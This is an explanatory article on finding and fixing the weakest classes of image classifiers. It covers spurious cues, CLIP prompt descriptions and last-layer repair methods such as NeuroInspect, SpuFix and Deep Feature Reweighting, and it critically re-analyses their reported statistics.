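Shao and colleagues first measured how well each class's images match its description. They took the average similarity between the images and the correct description, and subtracted the average similarity to the closest wrong description. A low value means that CLIP is likely to confuse the class with another. They used CLIP's own predictions in place of true labels, so the method needs no labelled images. They had GPT-3, a language model, write fuller descriptions for the tenth of classes with the lowest values, and gave more weight to the wordings that produced better matches.

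| Text given to CLIP | Worst-10 accuracy | Worst-100 accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.1% |
| "A photo of a" and the class name | 3.2% | 20.9% | 66.8% |
| Many wordings combined | 1.2% | 21.3% | 68.2% |
| Shao and colleagues' method | 5.2% | 24.0% | 67.7% |

The rise from 0% to 5.2% is a small improvement. Ten classes have 500 test images in total, so CLIP got 26 right, compared with 16 when the text was just "a photo of a" and the class name. Overall accuracy was half a percentage point lower than with many wordings combined.

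Most of the gain on the worst ten classes came from the fuller descriptions, because without them the method scored only 1.6%. It also mattered which classes received them, since worst-class results stopped improving, and then declined, once more than about 30% of the classes had them. Shao and colleagues suggest that strengthening the easy classes too hurts the weak ones. Poor descriptions evidently cause some of CLIP's failures, but accuracy on the worst ten classes stayed near zero even after the best available repair, so either the new descriptions were still inadequate or something else was wrong.

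### How to diagnose a weak class

Four checks, done in order, can distinguish most of these causes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 20 of 50 test images of otters, and a developer suspects that it relies on water.

The developer should first have someone relabel the images without seeing the official labels or the classifier's answers. In a large class, a random sample of the errors is enough. The relabeled images should also include some correct predictions, because checking only the errors can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose 6 of the 30 misclassified images contain no otter and the other labels are fine. Removing those 6 raises the accuracy by about five points, to 20 out of 44, or 45%, and leaves 24 real errors. If most of the 30 errors had been wrong or ambiguous labels, the developer should have corrected the test set and left the classifier alone.

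The next step is to check the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. If 15 of the 24 errors are in the "mink" column, the otter and mink classes probably overlap or look alike. A person should then try to tell them apart from the photographs, because if people can't, more training is unlikely to help. Similar classes tend to be mistaken for each other, so the "mink" row should also have many errors in the "otter" column. If the errors go mostly one way, towards a class that often appears with water, the classifier is probably using water as a cue for that class. If the errors are scattered over many classes, the classifier has too little evidence for "otter", perhaps because a cue is missing, there are too few images or the images vary widely.

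The developer can then measure the spurious gap. If 24 of the 44 otters are in water, and the classifier gets 14 of those right (58%) but only 6 of the 20 on land (30%), the gap is 28 points. If the land images did as well as the water images, about six more would be correct, so a missing cue explains at most about a quarter of the 24 errors. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the standard error of the gap is about 14 points with so few images. It would be worth collecting more photographs of otters on land before retraining the model. A gap near zero would make a missing cue unlikely, though a different cue could still favour a rival class. A negative gap would suggest that the classifier ties water more strongly to some other class.

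A gap alone doesn't prove that water is the cause, so the last check is to add or remove water without changing the animal. If adding water to the misclassified land images makes many of them correct, the classifier was missing its usual cue. If removing water from other misclassified images makes them correct, the classifier was treating water as a cue for another class. If neither edit changes much, the gap and the errors have some other cause. The developer should also make a neutral edit, such as replacing one patch of grass with another, because any edit can change a classifier's predictions.

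Chen and colleagues automated this kind of test with an image generator that can change one visual property at a time, such as the lighting or a person's eyebrows. Their program, DETECT, flags a property as influential if changing it lowers the model's confidence by more than 40%. A second model that can interpret images then classifies the property as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The generator doesn't isolate properties perfectly. For example, changing a person's glasses can slightly alter the eyebrows.

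One test used a network that was 99.7% accurate at recognising eyeglasses. In 86 of 415 generated images with an influential change, the change was to something irrelevant, such as eyebrow height or clothing. An influential cue may cause few errors, so to show that a cue makes a class weak, the developer has to edit that cue in the images the classifier gets wrong and count how many it then gets right.

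## What happened when the worst class of a real dataset was debugged?

Editing a cue in photographs requires someone to guess the cue first. NeuroInspect, a debugging method by Ju and colleagues, instead starts from a classifier's mistakes and works back to the features behind them. They applied it to the weakest class in each of two real datasets, sweet pea in Flowers102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower) and steak in Food-101. Accuracy rose from 33% to 58% on sweet pea and from 43% to 58% on steak. In both cases, the classifier lost about four correct answers on other classes for every one it gained on the target class.

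The paper is a 2023 preprint with no known peer-reviewed version or independent replication. The code is public, so others could repeat the experiments. According to the first author's GitHub profile, the debugging project ran from June 2022 to December 2023.

### From mistakes to features

NeuroInspect starts with images of the target class that the classifier gets wrong. For each one, it searches for the smallest change to the image's features that would make the last layer predict the correct class. An elastic-net penalty pushes most of the changes to zero and discourages very large ones, which leaves a short list of features that, if changed, would have corrected the mistake.

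Suppose the classifier labels a sweet pea as a petunia because the "petunia" logit is 3 higher than the "sweet pea" logit. Raising a feature by 1 adds its weight for each class to that class's logit, so the gap closes by the difference between the two weights. If that difference is 1.5 for a watermark feature and 0.5 for a petal feature, closing the gap takes a rise of 2 in the watermark feature or 6 in the petal feature, so the search will favour the watermark.

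It would rank the watermark highly even if the photograph already had one, because the weights are the same for every image. The class therefore depends on features near the top of the list more than rival classes do, but the image may already contain them.

The next step combines the lists. Ju and colleagues take the five features with the largest changes for each image, and keep those that make the top five for at least 3% of the images. They then draw a picture of what each remaining feature responds to. (They call the unit that outputs a feature a neuron, and refer to features by neuron number.)

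The usual way to draw such a picture is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the feature's value is as high as possible. The results are often hard to read, because one feature can respond to several unrelated things. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Ju and colleagues found a single feature that responded to long diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces. Their own technique, CLIP-Illusion, draws the feature as it would appear in one particular class. It adjusts the pixels to maximise

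$$(S + \epsilon)\,(f_n + \gamma z_c)$$

where f_n is the value of the feature, z_c is the logit of the class, S measures how well CLIP matches the picture to the name of the class, and ε and γ are settings. For the feature with three meanings, this gives diagonal lines when the class is "suspension bridge" and round holes when it is "saltshaker". A run of 400 steps took about 16 seconds on average.

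Ju and colleagues asked people which of three kinds of picture was easiest to understand. Eight computer vision practitioners chose CLIP-Illusion 80% of the time. Twenty people from outside the field chose it 43% of the time, barely more than a version without CLIP (40%). Neither group had to judge whether a feature was spurious, as a NeuroInspect user must.

CLIP can also mislead the user. ImageNet has a class called "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", and Ju and colleagues warn that a picture for this class may include the face of Donald Trump. The pictures for a classifier of Lego bricks were hard to interpret because CLIP has learned little about such images.

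For the two real datasets, a person looked at pictures of the 30 highest-ranked features and picked three that seemed unrelated to the class. For sweet pea, one of the three was neuron 1480, which responded to a watermark on some of the class's photographs. Ju and colleagues also tried an automatic score that compares each feature's picture with the typical features of the class. The score agreed with the person's choices on these two datasets, but it does not work for water and waterbirds, because the two do go together in the data.

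### The penalty on the probability ratio

The repair keeps the feature extractor fixed and retrains the last layer on the original training images, with a penalty if the target class relies on the chosen features more than other classes do. Deleting the target class's weights on those features could turn the cue into evidence against the class, as happened with the distant fireboat.

Let p_i be the probability of the target class i for some image, and let p′_i be its probability after setting feature k to zero. Their ratio is

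$$\frac{p_i}{p'_i} = \frac{e^{w_{ik} f_k}}{\sum_j p'_j \, e^{w_{jk} f_k}}$$

The numerator is the boost the feature gives the target class. The denominator is the average boost over all classes, weighted by each class's probability without the feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature favours the target class, and a ratio below 1 means the feature counts against it.

Here is an invented example with three classes that are equally likely without the watermark.

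| Case | Added to "sweet pea" logit | Added to "petunia" logit | Added to "geranium" logit | "Sweet pea" probability with the watermark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark favours sweet pea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58% | 1.73 |
| Only the rivals use the watermark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.47 |
| All classes use it equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| Uneven, but balanced on average | 1 | 1.49 | 0 | 33% | 1 |

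Ju and colleagues want the result in the third row. They state that holding the ratio at 1 is equivalent to making the feature's weight equal across classes. This is true for two classes but can fail for three, as in the last row, where the ratio is 1 but the watermark still makes "petunia" score higher than "sweet pea" and "sweet pea" higher than "geranium". With about a hundred classes, a model can satisfy the penalty in many such ways without removing the cue's influence.

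The full loss for retraining is

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \left| \frac{p_i}{p'_i} - o \right|$$

where L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, λ is the strength of the penalty (0.01 on the real datasets), and o is the ratio to aim for. The cross-entropy term does the work of correcting mistakes. As "sweet pea" loses support from the watermark, its loss on the training images rises, and retraining can bring the loss back down by giving more weight to other features of the flower.

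Ju and colleagues set o to 1 for the planted cues described below. For the real datasets, they set it to 1 plus a third of the amount by which the lowest ratio among the chosen features exceeded 1. This gave 1.003 for Flowers102 and 1.02 for Food-101, which implies lowest ratios of about 1.009 and 1.06. The weakest of the three features chosen for sweet pea therefore raised the class's probability by only about 1% of its value, for example from 30% to 30.3%. The other two may have mattered much more. The ratios also come from average features, so a cue that strongly affects a few images could still have a low ratio.

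### Tests with planted cues

Ju and colleagues first tested the method on spurious cues they already knew. In each of five scenarios, they used only 100 photographs to train classifiers to tell apart cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. Every training photograph of one class also showed a certain object or setting, which was the cue. They then measured accuracy on images of that class without the cue.

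They compared their penalty with a simpler one that shrinks the feature's contribution to the target class and ignores its weights for other classes. To check whether the classifier still depended on the cue, they used an older method that ranks named concepts, such as "chair", by how well adding them would correct a mistake. The last column of the table shows how often the planted cue ranked in the top three.

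| Class and planted cue | Test images | Accuracy before | Change with the simpler penalty | Change with the ratio penalty | Cue in the top three, before and after the ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, chair | 2,401 | 49.4% | −2.7 | +12.4 | 81.7%, 3.7% |
| Cat, book | 1,661 | 67.6% | −4.1 | +2.7 | 93.5%, 40.5% |
| Bird, sand | 1,562 | 58.5% | −6.5 | +19.3 | 94.4%, 89.3% |
| Dog, water | 2,302 | 39.2% | +4.7 | +3.2 | 85.0%, 41.7% |
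| Cat, keyboard | 1,632 | 54.5% | +7.7 | +23.3 | 38.3%, 8.0% |

The ratio penalty raised accuracy in all five scenarios, by 12 points on average, while the simpler penalty made almost no difference on average. Each scenario had more than 1,500 test images, so most of these changes are too large to be sampling noise. The results are good evidence that the weights of the other classes matter.

The gain in accuracy is less closely tied to the cue. Accuracy on birds rose by 19 points, although sand remained one of the top three explanations for 89% of the mistakes. For dogs, water's share fell by half, but accuracy rose by only three points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from retraining in general. Ju and colleagues do not report results for the other four animals, so part of the gain could also come from the classifier predicting "bird" or "cat" more often.

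The gains on Waterbirds were smaller. The user looked at pictures of 30 features in a ResNet-50 and chose six that responded to water or forest. Retraining with the penalty raised worst-class accuracy from 79.8% to 81.3% and worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 68.4%, but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points.

Ju and colleagues then switched to the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) with the highest worst-class accuracy. This raised the two figures to 83.9% and 72.4%, and lowered average accuracy by a further 0.7 points. The switch accounted for over 60% of the total gain on both measures. They did not try the same selection rule with standard training, so only the first 1.5 points of the gain on the worst class can be attributed to the penalty itself.

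JTT matched NeuroInspect's 83.9% accuracy on the worst class but had a lower average accuracy (86.8% against 90.7%). JTT's worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, far below the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported when they tuned it with group labels. DISC reached 89.4% on the worst class and 83.6% on the worst group, but it used an extra set of images that illustrate named concepts, while NeuroInspect used only the original training data.

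### Results for sweet pea and steak

Ju and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each real dataset and targeted the class with the lowest accuracy. They compared NeuroInspect with class weighting and focal loss. Their table identifies classes by number, so the names here come from the class lists on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. In Flowers102, number 3 is sweet pea and number 50 is petunia. In *Food-101*, number 93 is steak and number 8 is bread pudding.

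| Flowers102 | Sweet pea accuracy | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.33% | 84.66% | 33.33% (sweet pea) |
| Class weighting | 33.33% | 84.72% | 33.33% (sweet pea) |
| Focal loss | 33.33% | 84.76% | 33.33% (sweet pea) |
| NeuroInspect | 58.33% | 84.26% | 49.58% (petunia) |

| Food-101 | Steak accuracy | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
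| Original model | 43.2% | 82.65% | 43.2% (steak) |
| Class weighting | 53.6% | 82.99% | 53.6% (steak) |
| Focal loss | 39.6% | 82.69% | 39.6% (steak) |
| NeuroInspect | 58.0% | 82.20% | 54.0% (bread pudding) |

The rise in accuracy on sweet pea from 33.33% to 58.33% amounts to nine more test images classified correctly. According to TensorFlow, which distributes Flowers102, the dataset's official split gives every class 10 training images and 10 validation images and leaves the rest for testing. A table from the University of Waikato lists 56 images of sweet pea, which leaves 36 for testing. The accuracy of 33.33% is then 12 of 36, and 58.33% is 21 of 36.

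The figure for petunia fits the same split. Petunia is the largest class, with 258 images, because the dataset's creators merged two categories that turned out to be the same flower, according to the University of Waikato's copy of their notes. Subtracting 20 leaves 238 test images, and 118 of 238 is 49.58%.

Other numbers in the preprint fit the official division less well. Ju and colleagues give Flowers102 6,387 images and an average of 77.89 per class, which implies 82 classes rather than 102. The University of Waikato counts 8,189 images in the full dataset. No whole number of correct answers out of 6,149 rounds to the 84.72% in the class weighting row. The official division is still the best guess because it explains all the class accuracies exactly, but the totals for Flowers102 are approximate.

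On that basis, the drop in average accuracy corresponds to about 25 fewer correctly classified images. Sweet pea gained nine correct images, so the other classes together lost about 34. Ju and colleagues do not give the accuracy of each class, so the losses could be spread across many classes or concentrated in one or two. Petunia's accuracy could have been anywhere above 33% before the repair, and it may have fallen.

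*Food-101* (Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool, 2014) provides 250 test images for each class, or 25,250 in all.

| Method | Steak images correct, out of 250 | Change on steak | Approximate change on all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 108 | | |
| Class weighting | 134 | +26 | +60 |
| Focal loss | 99 | −9 | +19 |
| NeuroInspect | 145 | +37 | −151 |

NeuroInspect gained 37 correct answers on steak but lost about 151 on the other classes. Class weighting gained 26 on steak and also improved the other classes. Compared with class weighting, NeuroInspect got 11 more steak images right but about 200 fewer images right overall. Its worst-class accuracy was higher by one image, with 135 correct on bread pudding (54.0%) against class weighting's 134 on steak (53.6%).

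Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for. Someone who needs to recognise steak might accept 151 new errors spread over a hundred other classes, but the errors would be less acceptable if most of them were in a few classes of similar dishes. Food-101 has separate classes for filet mignon, prime rib and pork chop, and a classifier that predicts "steak" more often is likely to mislabel images from those classes.

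### How much could be luck?

A class's accuracy on its test images estimates its accuracy on all such images. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the number of test images classified correctly. These intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

| Class and model | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet pea, original model | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20% to 50% |
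| Sweet pea, NeuroInspect | 21 of 36 | 58% | 42% to 73% |
| Steak, original model | 108 of 250 | 43% | 37% to 49% |
| Steak, class weighting | 134 of 250 | 54% | 47% to 60% |
| Steak, NeuroInspect | 145 of 250 | 58% | 52% to 64% |
| Bread pudding, NeuroInspect | 135 of 250 | 54% | 48% to 60% |

The repair may have helped sweet pea even though its two intervals overlap. If the results before and after the repair came from separate sets of photographs, the interval for the gain would run from about 3 to 47 points for sweet pea and from about 6 to 23 points for steak.

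Both models classified the same photographs, so a paired test such as McNemar's is more appropriate. McNemar's test ignores the images that both models got right or both got wrong, and compares the number of mistakes the repair corrected with the number of correct answers it turned into mistakes. Ju and colleagues report only totals, which give the difference between these two numbers but not the numbers themselves.

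For sweet pea the difference is nine, and the conclusion depends on how many correct answers the repair spoiled.

| Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 21 | 12 | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the repair were equally likely to fix a wrong answer or spoil a correct one. At the usual 5% level, the gain is significant if the repair spoiled at most four of the 12 correct answers. That seems likely for a small change to the last layer, but confirming it would require the predictions for each image.

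The gain on steak is statistically significant whatever the missing numbers are. Even in the least favourable case, where the repair corrected all 142 mistakes but spoiled 105 of the 108 correct answers, the p-value would be about 0.02. Chance differences in which steak photographs were in the test set therefore can't easily explain the gain. NeuroInspect's lead of 11 images over class weighting is much less certain, because its p-value could be anywhere from 0.001 to about 0.5.

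None of these calculations covers the luck of training. Two runs of the same method can give different results for a class, because each run shuffles the training images differently. Ju and colleagues report one result per method, with no repeated runs or standard deviations. (Choosing a class because it scored lowest also makes some later improvement likely.)

The other methods' results show roughly how much the number of correct images in a class can change. Sweet pea stayed at 12 under both class weighting and focal loss, so a jump to 21 looks unusual. Steak went from 108 to 134 with class weighting and to 99 with focal loss, so 145 is less impressive.

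It is unclear why steak accuracy rose with class weighting. Ju and colleagues set aside 15% of each Food-101 class for validation, which leaves every class with the same number of training images, give or take one. Weighting by class frequency has practically no effect on such balanced data, so if they used it, the 26 extra steak images classified correctly came from variation between training runs or from additional training. If they instead gave steak a higher weight because the model classified it poorly, class weighting was a real competitor, and it did nearly as well without lowering average accuracy.

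Results from other researchers also suggest that the training recipe matters. With ordinary training, Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50s reached 50.0% on the worst class of Flowers102 when they started from ImageNet weights. On the worst class of Food-101, they reached 48.4% or 55.2%, depending on the starting weights. NeuroInspect's repaired models reached 49.6% on Flowers102 and 54.0% on Food-101. The comparison is loose because the training conditions differed, but ordinary training can evidently do about as well as the repair on the weakest class.

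### Did removing the cue cause the gain?

Even if the gain is real, it could come from something other than reduced reliance on the watermark. NeuroInspect retrains the last layer for up to 20 more passes through the training data, and Ju and colleagues do not report what the same retraining achieves without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds.

Another useful control would be to penalise three features chosen at random from the same 30. If sweet pea improved just as much, the person's judgement about which features were spurious would have contributed nothing. A stricter control would penalise three features that the person considered part of the flower, which should lower accuracy if Ju and colleagues are right about why the penalty works.

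A third control would measure the trade-off between classes. Somebody could raise the bias for "steak" until the classifier got 145 steak images right, then count the correct answers lost on other classes. If there were fewer than 151, NeuroInspect would be a poor way to raise accuracy on steak. The share of "steak" answers that are correct would also be informative, but the preprint gives only the accuracy of the class.

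It is also unclear whether the mistakes that NeuroInspect analysed came from validation images or test images. If they came from the test set, the repair used information about the same images later used to evaluate it. The resulting bias would probably be limited, because the person chose features by looking at pictures rather than by trying all 4,060 possible sets of three and keeping the most accurate. Still, the ranking would favour features that matter for those mistakes.

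If the mistakes came from the validation set, there were too few to provide much evidence. The official split has only ten validation images of sweet pea. At about one-third accuracy, the model would misclassify six or seven of them, and a feature would pass the 3% threshold by making the top five for just one image. Food-101 would have provided around 64 validation mistakes on steak, a much better basis for a ranking.

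Some of the errors Ju and colleagues describe may not come from spurious correlations. In one flower example, the features behind the mistakes responded to the shape of the flowers, and Ju and colleagues attribute the errors to the predominance of certain shapes in the training images. Shape is a core feature, so a classifier trained on too few shapes of a flower needs more varied examples, which a penalty on a spurious feature such as a watermark would not provide.

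The most direct check is to compare accuracy on test images with and without a watermark. Suppose 12 of the 36 sweet pea photographs have one, and the original model gets 7 of those right (58%) but only 5 of the other 24 (21%). If the repair works by closing that gap, it should raise the 5 to 14, which would account for all nine new correct answers. A similar improvement in both groups would suggest that the repair had only made the model more likely to predict "sweet pea" in general.

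The formula for the largest possible gain also limits how many of the 36 photographs can have a watermark if missing watermarks explain the whole improvement. If accuracy on the watermarked images did not change, the original model must have been right on 58% of them. It was right on only 12 photographs in total, so at most 20 could have a watermark. Anyone with the dataset could check this in a few minutes by counting them.

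## What do repairs of the last layer achieve on larger datasets?

NeuroInspect repaired one class on each of two datasets with about a hundred classes. Other researchers have changed the last layer of classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, which made the classifiers rely less on spurious cues. One of these repairs also raised worst-group accuracy by up to 41 points on smaller benchmarks. Most of the published results don't measure accuracy on weak classes, so it is harder to tell whether any of those classes became much more accurate.

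### Why change only the last layer?

Training a whole network means passing every image through it many times. To retrain only the last layer, a developer passes each image through the network once, saves its features, and fits a linear classifier to them with logistic regression, a standard method. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on 1.2 million images this way. Once they had the features, retraining took minutes on a single graphics processor.

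Repairing only the last layer works only if the network has already learned the core features. To find out whether it had, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then tested each model on ordinary Waterbirds images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
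|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The model in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, and it classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly. On grey backgrounds it did almost as well as the model trained on balanced backgrounds. It had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

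These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have learned features useful for recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on two-part pictures. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 as the spurious cue, and the bottom half, which determined the class, showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the cue matched the class in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the class from the features with close to the best possible accuracy. When the cue always matched, this still worked well for digits and clothing but not for cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. Similarly, a new last layer would do little to improve accuracy on ImageNet's "puck" class if the network had never learned features of the puck itself.

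### SpuFix

While NeuroInspect starts from a classifier's mistakes, SpuFix, the repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, starts from differences among a class's training images. Some hummingbird photographs show a feeder and others don't, so the feeder's contribution to the "hummingbird" logit varies from image to image.

To isolate such contributions, Neuhaus and colleagues multiply each feature of an image by its weight for the class. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds combinations of these products that vary together across the class's training images. This splits the logit of class k into an average and a list of separate contributions:

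$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_{l} \alpha_l(x)$$

Here f̄_k is the average logit of the class over its own training images, and α_l(x) is how much component l raises or lowers the logit for image x.

People then decide which components are spurious. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most and generated a picture of each by starting from a grey image and adjusting its pixels to raise α. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. The pictures would look like noise unless the network were robust, meaning trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels.

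A machine learning researcher looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α, and heat maps of the regions responsible. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all thousand classes. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and 322 remained, in 233 classes, after a second person reviewed them.

The repair itself is a subtraction. If S_k is the set of spurious components for class k, the new logit is

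$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x), 0)$$

Suppose the average "hummingbird" logit is 8 and the best rival class scores 5 on each of three images.

| Image | Feeder component | All other components | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | +4 | +1 | 13 | 9 |
| Feeder without a bird | +4 | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| Hummingbird without a feeder | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

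After SpuFix, the classifier no longer labels the empty feeder "hummingbird", and it still labels the bird at the feeder correctly. But it still misses the bird without a feeder, because SpuFix doesn't change negative contributions.

SpuFix can't raise a logit, so applying it to one class can only lower that class's accuracy or leave it unchanged, although competing classes may gain. It can therefore repair errors caused by class extension or by a rival class's cue, but it can't help a class that is weak because its usual cue is missing.

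Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred the repair to other classifiers without any new labels or training. For each spurious component, they found the direction in the new classifier's features that best tracked α over the class's training images, then removed its positive part in the same way. This should work because models trained on the same photographs tend to learn the same cues. Across 89 ImageNet models, Wang and colleagues found that the spurious gaps of individual classes were similar from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.69.

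### What does the Spurious ImageNet score measure?

Spurious ImageNet contains 75 images for each of 100 classes, all showing a cue for the class without the object itself. Neuhaus and colleagues took the images from OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs. They included an image only if two people agreed that the object was absent and at least two of four classifiers still predicted the class.

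The score is the area under the curve (AUC). For "hummingbird", it is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random test photograph of the bird than to a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The mean AUC is the average over the 100 classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy, before and after SpuFix | Mean AUC, before and after SpuFix |
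|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.2%, 81.2% | 0.851, 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ViT-B, trained only on ImageNet | 81.1%, 81.1% | 0.850, 0.859 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0%, 85.9% | 0.917, 0.925 |

These scores measure reliance on natural cues. The repair helped most on the robust ResNet-50, the network in which people had identified the components, and gains on the other networks were small. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with separate classes for flags and bird feeders, raised the ViT-B's score from 0.850 to 0.917. This gain is about seven times what SpuFix added, though pre-training takes far more compute.

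Some classes changed much more than the average. On the robust ResNet-50, the AUC rose from 0.332 to 0.932 for "bookshop" and from 0.279 to 0.819 for "flagpole", and it rose for 95 of the 100 classes. These figures do not show which classes gained or lost correct answers, because AUC does not measure accuracy.

The same model's overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points, or about 300 of the 50,000 validation images. Neuhaus and colleagues consider this loss partly welcome, since some of the lost answers were right only because of the cue. In classes such as "balance beam", cropping often removes the object from the test image. Anyone trying to raise the accuracy of those classes would still count the lost answers against the repair.

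The test also favours SpuFix, because the components that it removes helped to select the test images. To check for this bias, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 more images without using any model: ten feeders, ten canal scenes without a gondola and ten flags without a flagpole. The robust ResNet-50 gave the spurious answer for 21 of them before the repair and 7 after it. The sample is small, but such a large drop suggests that the benefit is real.

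A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many images. One large classifier had an AUC of 0.93 on "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the class's cue-only images, which show handwriting, as quills. It was slightly more confident about real quills, and AUC depends only on that difference in confidence. On "puck", the same classifier had an AUC of 0.69 and got every cue-only image wrong.

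### Spuriosity rankings

To deal with missing cues, Wang and colleagues retrain the last layer on images without the usual cue. They find those images by giving every training image of a class a spuriosity score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where S is the set of spurious features for the class, r_i(x) is the value of feature i for the image, and μ_i and σ_i are that feature's mean and standard deviation within the class. If water is the only spurious feature for "otter", an otter on dry land might score −2, meaning that its water feature is two standard deviations below the class average.

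Five crowd workers judged each of the five most influential features per class, and a feature counted as spurious if most of the workers thought it showed the background or a separate object. This gave 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Some votes were close. For "Alpine ibex", three workers thought one feature responded to the mountains behind the animal, and two thought it responded to the ibex.

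Neuhaus and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting only cues that could trigger the class on their own. Even so, crowd workers had marked no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbirds, where the cue is a feeder. The two lists differ a lot, and a repair can only address the cues on the list it uses.

Wang and colleagues tuned the existing last layer on the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity, out of about 1,300, from each of the 357 classes. They stopped once the average spurious gap fell below five points, to avoid overfitting to unusual images. Across five models, the gap shrank by 10 to 20 points and validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. The cues were natural, but both figures are averages that measure reliance and overall accuracy, not the accuracy of any particular class.

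Two comparisons suggest that the choice of images mattered. Tuning on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Tuning on 100 images that the model had originally misclassified closed it only slightly more and substantially lowered overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspect that many misclassified images have wrong labels, which would make them poor training material.

The gap shrank partly because accuracy fell on images with strong spurious cues. The repaired models were about equally accurate at all levels of spuriosity, while models tuned on random images were far more accurate where the cue was strong. If the gap shrank by 15 points while average accuracy on the same classes fell by 2, and the change varied evenly along the spuriosity ranking, accuracy would have risen by 5.5 points on images with the weakest cues and fallen by 9.5 points on those with the strongest.

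Individual classes can also have large gaps even when the average gap is below five points, because positive and negative gaps cancel out. In classes with a negative gap, such as "car wheel", the classifier already does well on low-spuriosity images, so tuning on those images could widen the gap. The tuning set also contained no images from the other 643 classes. Some of the lost accuracy may have been in those classes, since they were never the correct label during tuning.

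### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, discards the last layer and trains a new one on data in which the cue is no longer informative. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Assemble a small set of images with equally many from each group, for example as many waterbirds on land as on water.
3. Compute the features of those images and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression.

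On the benchmarks, they kept every validation image from the smallest group and drew the same number from each of the other groups. They repeated the fit ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights. An ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, set many weights to zero. The penalty's strength was the only setting they had to tune.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that images held back from the original training worked significantly better for repairing the last layer than reused training images. A network already fits its training images closely, so probably few of them still reveal what is wrong with the last layer. NeuroInspect reused its training images, which may have limited its gains.

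| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, DFR | Average accuracy, standard training | Average accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (planted cue) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (natural cue) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

These gains are about as large as group DRO's, but DFR retrains only the last layer and needs group labels only for the validation images. The four-point losses in average accuracy come mostly from images that show the usual cue, which carry most of the weight in these averages.

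On Waterbirds, worst-class accuracy must also have risen by at least five points. Before the repair, one group was 74.9% accurate. The test set splits each class evenly between backgrounds, so that group's class was at most 87.5% accurate. After the repair, every group, and therefore every class, was at least 92.9% accurate.

On CelebA, however, accuracy on the blond class as a whole may have fallen, even though the gain for the worst group, blond men, was larger. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set (about 6% of blond faces), accuracy on the class could have been as high as 97% before the repair and as low as 88.3% after it.

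Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. They kept a ResNet-50's features fixed and fitted new last layers to ordinary photographs, to photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds, or to both. The layer fitted to ordinary photographs scored 92% on objects against a black background and 86% on objects with swapped backgrounds, so misleading backgrounds evidently caused errors. Fitting the layer to swapped backgrounds improved accuracy on both tests and on objects pasted onto paintings. Fitting it to both kinds of photograph kept the drop in accuracy on the original test images small. The classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds from natural photographs, but the tests used edited images. The results are also averages over all nine classes.

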